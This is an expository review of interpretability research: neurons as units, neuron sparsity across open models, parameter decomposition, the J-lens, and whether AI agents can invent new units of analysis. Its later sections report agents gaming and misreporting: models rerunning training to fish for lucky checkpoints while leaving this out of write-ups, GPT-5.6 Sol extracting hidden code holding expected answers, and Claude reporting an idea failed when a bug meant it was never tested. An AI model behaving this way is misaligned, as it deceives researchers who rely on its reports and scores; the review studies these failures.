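Labels for dictionary features may predict only what the dictionary's encoder does. Neurons remove part of this circularity because the network itself computes their activity and passes it on. The simulation test goes further by measuring the change in the network's own loss, so no language model has to judge whether the description sounds right.

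The choice of unit can still be wrong. Suppose a network has one neuron for blue squares and another for blue circles, and both push the residual stream towards "blue". Each neuron has an accurate description and a single mode, and simulating its activity repairs the damage from removing it. But if later layers respond only to the combined push, the right unit to study is the two neurons together.

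A researcher could test this by weakening one neuron and strengthening the other so that their combined contribution stays the same. If the output does not change, later layers are not using the neurons separately. An agent that describes neurons one at a time would have no reason to run this test.

The 90% estimate relies more on judgement, because someone has to decide whether Colorado and tornadoes count as two jobs or one. A person or model that believes in recursive generalization may find connections that a sceptic would reject. The estimate would be less biased if judges saw real groups of texts mixed with artificial combinations, without knowing which were which.

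### What a neuron adds to the stream

Shone and Dunlap took a different approach in work from Anthropic's Fellows Program dated 23 November. They studied what each neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what makes it fire, and used this to answer three common objections to treating neurons as the units of interpretation.

The first objection is that a neuron fires on unrelated inputs. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron fires on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron makes "John" more likely. It does this only when its activity is negative, because its gate is closed otherwise. An automated description of when the neuron activates did not mention John.

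Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to read each neuron's output and estimated that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. Earlier reports of polysemantic neurons mostly concerned inputs, so they do not conflict with this estimate. The figure depends on the J-lens and on what counts as unrelated, but it suggests that many neurons have a simpler role when judged by their outputs.

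The second objection is that a concept's representation may change from layer to layer, which would make neurons in different layers hard to relate. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, though the experiment could easily have shown otherwise.

The third objection is that facts are spread over many neurons, and the results partly support it. Researchers usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still follow how the model recalled it. But to explain a fact this way, a researcher has to find the right group of neurons.

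In their second post, Shone and Dunlap report that steering a model through its neurons works about as well as using trained methods. This makes neurons a useful way to steer with little compute, but successful steering is weak evidence that a method uses the right units, as the colour example showed.

### A smaller share but a larger number

Goodfire's sparsity result came from a single model. On 28 November, a group writing as inneratom-ai (2026) published the same kind of measurement for 23 open models, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. They measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token to limit the rise in loss to Goodfire's 2.9%.

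In all four families of ordinary models, without experts, the share of neurons needed fell as the models grew. In Google's Gemma 3, it dropped from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rose:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
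| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Gemma 3's total number of neurons grows 36-fold across the family. Multiplying by the fall in the share gives

36 × (21.5 / 37.9) ≈ 20

So both sides can cite the same data. Large models are proportionally sparser, as expected from Goodfire's account, but explaining a single token in the largest Gemma model may involve 286,000 neurons. A particular behaviour might depend on far fewer, because the count covers everything that helps the model predict the next token.

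The group also questioned Goodfire's headline figure. Goodfire kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%. It left untouched a *shared expert*, which is active on every token. Counting that expert too, inneratom-ai found that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. This is the result one gets if the shared expert has 512 neurons:

(320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) = 0.18

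When the group ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same loss. That is still a small share, but it is about 1.5 times 7.8%.

The router may also make expert neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sends an expert mostly legal text, a neuron in that expert will seem to specialise in law even if it would respond to many other things. In two mixture-of-experts models, the group replaced the router's sorting with a standard clustering program that put similar tokens together. Neurons looked almost as selective within these clusters as they had with the router. The group has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on the token itself, so the concern may not apply there.

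### Sceptics

Reactions to Cammarata's essay ranged from outright dismissal to one researcher calling it a major moment in scientific history. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* relays the criticisms that MIT Technology Review collected. Potts, the Stanford researcher who had criticised the enthusiasm for SAEs, thought the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field.

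Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so they need not contradict each other. A person can know what every part of a machine responds to without knowing how the parts together produce a result, as in the earlier microprocessor thought experiment. Cammarata says that some people have taken his claims too far, and he considers it an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

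Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the outlook for interpretability. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) adds that he thinks the essay stretches the word "readable" too far. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had turned from full reverse-engineering to practical safety problems almost a year earlier. Neurons with clearer labels would not change those plans much unless they also improved results on practical tasks.

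Goodfire also has a stake in the debate. It sells interpretability tools, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's stake is a reason to want people outside the company to test the findings, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong.

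The choice of texts may matter more than any of these opinions. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which documents Goodfire used, since interpretability is supposed to help with behaviour that nobody expected. The post suggests trying gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, odd tokens that make models misbehave, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. Descriptions based on ordinary text could do well on ordinary text but fail on all of these. The post also proposes judging an explanation by whether it predicts behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

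### Superposition elsewhere in the network

In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that in well-trained models close to full capacity, superposition might be absent from neurons and still be common in the residual stream.

One reason is that the residual stream has to compress much more than a single layer of neurons does. In a hypothetical model with 40 layers, 16,000 neurons per layer and a residual stream of 4,000 dimensions, 640,000 neurons write to the same 4,000 dimensions. That is 160 output directions for every dimension, so the directions have to overlap. Within one layer, each neuron has its own activation value, so they don't need to overlap.

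Another reason is interference. If 100 features are active at equal strength in random directions in that stream, a neuron that reads one of them also picks up noise of about

√(100 / 4,000) = 0.16

times the strength of the feature. A neuron that ignores weak readings can remove most of this. If the neurons stored overlapping features as well, their outputs would contain further interference. Linsefors thinks that superposition everywhere would cause too much noise and that correcting the errors would probably cost more than it was worth.

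Linsefors also points to a Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into components. It finds fewer active components in the MLP blocks than there are neurons, but a network that packed extra functions into its neurons should have more components than neurons. This evidence is weaker because the method is itself a trained decomposition and could miss components.

If Linsefors is right, neurons could be good units for MLP blocks, while activations in the residual stream still need another method. Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, makes a similar prediction in Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, where he says that no single tool will win. He considers MLPs fairly sparse and tractable already. He would study the residual stream with methods that find groups of dimensions, and attention by decomposing the weights.

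### Who did the work, and how quickly others tested it

Human researchers proposed this change of units. After many months of studying neurons, Cammarata reinterpreted circuits he had helped discover. Others had kept working on neurons while dictionaries were popular. In November 2025, the research group Transluce showed that circuits made of neurons can be both sparse and faithful, and inneratom-ai credits that work as a foundation.

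Agents made it practical to examine large numbers of neurons. They ran the experiments behind Goodfire's descriptions, and a Claude agent chose some of the neurons that Shone and Dunlap used for detection and steering. Cammarata wants researchers to study networks directly with experiments "at agentic scale". But the agents in these projects worked on neurons because people had told them to. None of the published accounts describes an agent that started with a dictionary, noticed that the dictionary's units were wrong and switched to neurons.

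The outside tests came quickly. The 23-model comparison appeared 44 days after Cammarata's essay and 18 days after Goodfire's measurements. It required only open models and a program that removes neurons and records the loss, with no new theory. By contrast, the misreading of the car circuit lasted seven years, from 2019 to 2026, until one of the people who had made it corrected it.

The claim that 90% of poles have one main job is slower to test because someone has to decide what counts as a job. inneratom-ai said when it published the comparison that its next project would be a labelling study to test that figure.

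## Whether AI agents can invent new units of analysis

The agents that described Goodfire's neurons did not have to decide whether neurons were worth describing. Changing the unit of analysis means noticing that the current units fail, proposing others, building a method to extract them, and persuading sceptics with a fair test. Agents can clearly build such methods. They are good at finding errors in particular results, but that is easier than noticing that a whole kind of unit is wrong. Their record on fair tests is mixed. Nobody seems to have published a case in which an agent proposed a new kind of unit.

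Two recent inventions illustrate what the four tasks require. Goodfire's parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into parts, and Anthropic's J-lens finds directions that make a model likely to output particular words.

### Splitting the weights

Researchers developed parameter decomposition because they were dissatisfied with dictionary methods. A transcoder approximates a layer using a function of a different form, so its latents are hard to relate to the layer's own weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) add in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that researchers have struggled to apply such methods to attention layers. The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms* explains parameter decomposition as a kind of unmerging. If someone had built a model by adding together the weights of many small networks, each needed only occasionally, the method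 would try to recover those networks.

It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + …

Each piece takes a weighted sum of the incoming activations, using the weights in its V, and writes the result along its direction U. A remainder term holds whatever the sum of the pieces leaves out. A small network, trained alongside the pieces, estimates how necessary each piece is at each token. The pieces are trained so that as few as possible are necessary on any input, and so that removing any combination of the unnecessary ones, wholly or partly, barely changes the model's output.

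The program needs to test different combinations because pieces can cancel out. Suppose one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a program that only removed them together would wrongly classify both as unnecessary. Removing either one alone changes the output by 5, which shows that the model uses both. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the program samples some at random and searches for others that change the output most. Goodfire calls the method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD.

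In a simple case, this requirement also rules out the "blue square" error. Suppose an object's activations are the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction. A "blue square" piece would have to respond to blue squares and contribute nothing on other objects, where it is supposed to be unnecessary. But the activations for a blue square and a red circle add up to the same total as those for a red square and a blue circle. Since each piece takes a weighted sum, its responses must obey

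blue square + red circle = red square + blue circle

For a "blue square" piece, this would mean 1 + 0 = 0 + 0, which is false. For a "blue" piece, it would mean 1 + 0 = 0 + 1, which is true. A sparse autoencoder can learn a "blue square" latent because its ReLU and offset can keep the latent at zero unless the input is both blue and square.

The results were less clean on a real language model. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a small model with four layers and 67 million parameters into about 10,000 working pieces, of which an average of 205 were necessary at each token. The pieces split less than transcoder latents, but some seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether their weighted sum was positive or negative, much like the two poles of a gated neuron. Keeping only the necessary pieces raised the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, about the level it had reached after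 12% of its training. A short search for damaging removals found some that did moderate harm, but a search eight times as long found some that ruined the output.

The team also used the pieces to rewrite part of how the model predicts emoticons, and the edit had the effect they expected.

Comparing VPD with transcoders was difficult because their units differ in size. A cross-layer transcoder's latent can write to several layers, while VPD uses pieces from two matrices to describe one MLP block. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore counted active units in three ways. With each method's usual training, VPD gave the better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy on all three counts. When they trained and tested the methods on matched objectives, VPD was no longer consistently better, although its results depended less on the training objective.

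A predecessor, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), set out the basic requirements for the pieces, but it removed them only at random, and the early methods worked mainly on toy networks. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan et al., 2026) already offers a rival way to divide the weights, including a version that needs no data. So the problem of arbitrary division may recur with weights.

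### Words a model is ready to say

The logit lens skips a model's later layers, which works only if every layer represents things in the same coordinates. In early layers, the result is usually nonsense. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces the J-lens to correct this by measuring how a small change to an activation affects the final layer.

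For one prompt, these effects form a table of derivatives called a Jacobian. The J-lens averages them:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the activation vector at the chosen layer and one token position, and h_final is the final layer's vector at that position or a later one. The average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts. To read an activation, a program calculates

token scores = softmax(W_U norm(Jh))

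where W_U is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final activations into scores for tokens, and norm rescales the vector. The highest scores give a short list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later.

Averaging can hide a direction whose effect varies between contexts. Suppose a push along one direction raises the score for "Paris" by 2 in every context, while a push along another raises it by 4 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 4 in the rest. The averages are 2 and 0, so the lens associates only the first direction with "Paris", even though the second also affects the word's score in a way that depends on what the model is doing at the time.

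The J-lens has one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. Unlike an SAE's directions, these are defined by their effects on the model's output. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", neither of which appeared in the prompt or the answer.

The team chose these directions because the model can put them into words, then tested whether it also reasons with them. Suppressing them left the model fluent but made it worse at complex unspoken reasoning. In another experiment, the team trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better even when nobody interrupted it, and removing the new representations undid most of the improvement. This is strong evidence that the directions matter, because the theory had predicted the effect of an unusual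 kind of training.

The basic version of the lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token. Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model, and most of the model's features lie outside the space it describes. There are also more token directions than dimensions, so many combinations of directions can produce the same activation. The team prefers sparse combinations, but its limit on how many directions to combine is somewhat arbitrary.

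To help outsiders judge the work, Anthropic published invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026). Nanda's commentary includes an independent replication of some findings on an open model. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* accepts that the lens is finding something significant, but warns that it is easy to read too much into after-the-fact explanations. *J-Lens A Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports less success with a much older and smaller model.

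### Where the ideas came from

People seem to have had the main idea in both cases. Goodfire's paper lists eight authors, all of them people, and the J-lens came from Anthropic's interpretability team. Ayonrinde led the project that produced the J++ lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey explain that it improves the average by sorting activations into clusters and largely discarding those that give poor readings. Coding assistants may have written much of the software, but nobody seems to have credited an AI system with either invention.

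Both methods used old mathematics. Goodfire compares its method to singular value decomposition, a standard way to break up a matrix, and Jacobians are textbook calculus. The new step was seeing that these tools could address a particular complaint about existing units. A model trained on the literature of many fields might be well placed to make such connections.

### An agent that improved a dictionary

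The nearest published case involves this kind of borrowing. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* describes how a researcher told Claude Opus 4.6 to improve SAEs on artificial data and left it running overnight. The data came from 16,000 known features, so a program could calculate an F1 score (where 1 is perfect) for how well the latents' activity matched them. The best earlier design scored 0.88. Claude's design reached 0.95 by morning and 0.97 within another day, with occasional hints.

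Some of the improvements were already options in the researcher's code. But Claude also found a 2010 paper that the researcher had never heard of and turned its algorithm into a new encoder. An ordinary SAE computes which latents are active in a single pass, while Claude's version refines its first estimate over a few more passes. Bart Bussmann, a co-author of Goodfire's paper, reported that Claude agents had reached 0.989 on the same benchmark with a different change. Their method tests whether removing each active latent would worsen the reconstruction, and switches off those that aren't needed.

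Neither change introduces a new unit, because the latents are still directions in activation space. *SynthSAEBench* builds its data from linear features, so an agent that proposed a different unit, such as curves, would have scored badly even if that unit were the right one for language models.

The experiment also shows how much the agent depended on having the right score. More refinement passes explained more of the variance but made the latents match the true features less well. On a real language model, where nobody knows the true features, an agent could easily have mistaken this for progress. The researcher has not yet shown that the new encoder helps on real models. Early results were mixed, and properly testing one change can cost more than $1,000 in computing.

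Claude was also too confident in concluding that ideas had failed. In one experiment, a bug kept the code from ever testing the idea, but Claude reported that the idea did not work. It also tended to keep building on its first successes until the researcher pushed it to try something different. An agent with both habits could reject a new unit because of a bug and go back to refining the old one.

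### Research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents more freedom in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each. The agents handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the researchers who wrote the unpublished papers reviewed the agents' papers and judged both to be clear rejections.

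One question came close to a request for new units. The agent had to find out whether a model's personality can be broken down into traits that correspond to changes in its weights. It planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. It chose five traits by hand, such as "formal" and "cheerful", and the reviewer objected that nothing justified this choice. Kirgis and colleagues had also told the agent to look in the weights, and deciding to look there was much of the creative step in parameter decomposition.

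The other agent looked for signals inside a model for tabular data that would reveal when its predictions were becoming less accurate. It tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours. With 110 hours left, it decided to write a paper arguing that no such signal existed. The reviewer called this "proof by example". An agent this quick to give up might also have abandoned parameter decomposition, whose early versions worked only on toy networks.

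The agents did much better at finding problems in their own work. The personality agent compared its method with a rival that had the same training budget, and abandoned its main claim when the result contradicted it. AI reviewers also raised many of the criticisms that the human experts later made. But the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and never revisited the original idea. The study covers only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar faults.

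A much larger experiment had a similar result. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a project in which agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims. Maier concludes that the agents checked work reliably when they ran the code but had few new ideas. But rerunning code is a poor way to discover that a study used the wrong unit of analysis.

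Someone also has to decide which new units are worth building. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose between two AI safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 out of 20 tests, so the best model barely beat chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Experts often disagree too, as the 77% figure shows, so even their judgement would be an imperfect score for training agents.

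### When a score is not enough

These results suggest that agents do well when they have a score to improve. The agents that beat 28 researchers at reducing faults such as deception could check their scores after every attempt. Agents have no such score for choosing between latents, neurons and pieces of the weights, as Goodfire's three ways of counting active units show.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one that the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time, and both failed. After an adjustment for training speed, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

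Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both reran nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. If a useless method's score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 20 runs will be about 1.9 points above the average, which could look like a real gain. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up did not mention its own reruns.

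Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind in their agents. This may be because the agents had no numerical target that a lucky run could reach, but two projects are too few to tell. The evaluation group METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on scored software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. A score for units would therefore need tests that the agent could not see and could not retry until it passed by luck.

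Whether AI agents can invent something also seems to depend on how deep the change is. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Recent improvements include four that people made with help from AI systems. But people invented Muon, a 2024 change to how the weights are adjusted that cut training time by 21%. Everyone was scored the same way, so the scoring can't explain why people made the deeper change.

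### What a proof checker supplies

The best evidence that AI can do more than make small improvements comes from mathematics. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. OpenAI's models also found that the exact exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices, is 9/4. Many researchers had expected it to be 2, so AI systems can reach conclusions that many experts did not expect.

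Long proofs usually need intermediate concepts too, and an AI system may have to invent some of them. Checking the whole proof by computer rewards useful concepts indirectly, because a proof that relies on bad ones is unlikely to work. The check is also exact, so an invalid proof won't pass however many times it is submitted, whereas a useless training method may well produce one good run by chance in twenty tries.

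However, the checker shows only that a conclusion follows from the definitions used in the proof. Mathematicians had stated the Riemann hypothesis precisely long before Claude worked on it, but in interpretability, choosing the units is part of deciding what a correct explanation would be. A program could verify every step in a proof about "blue square" latents without showing that the network uses them.

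Researchers could get closer to a checker by scoring units on how well they help an agent predict the results of hidden edits to a network. The agent could use any units, but the length of its explanation would be limited. This would reward a good new unit without specifying its form. The choice of edits would still matter, since edits made only along dictionary directions would favour dictionaries.

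Epoch AI's approach also suggests a direct test of invention. Researchers could take a model trained before anyone published parameter decomposition, give it transcoders and a network whose attention layers transcoders explain badly, and see whether it proposes dividing the weights. A newer model might already know the method. When Epoch AI tried its task on GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the human method for that task, the model partly reimplemented it without mentioning where the idea came from.
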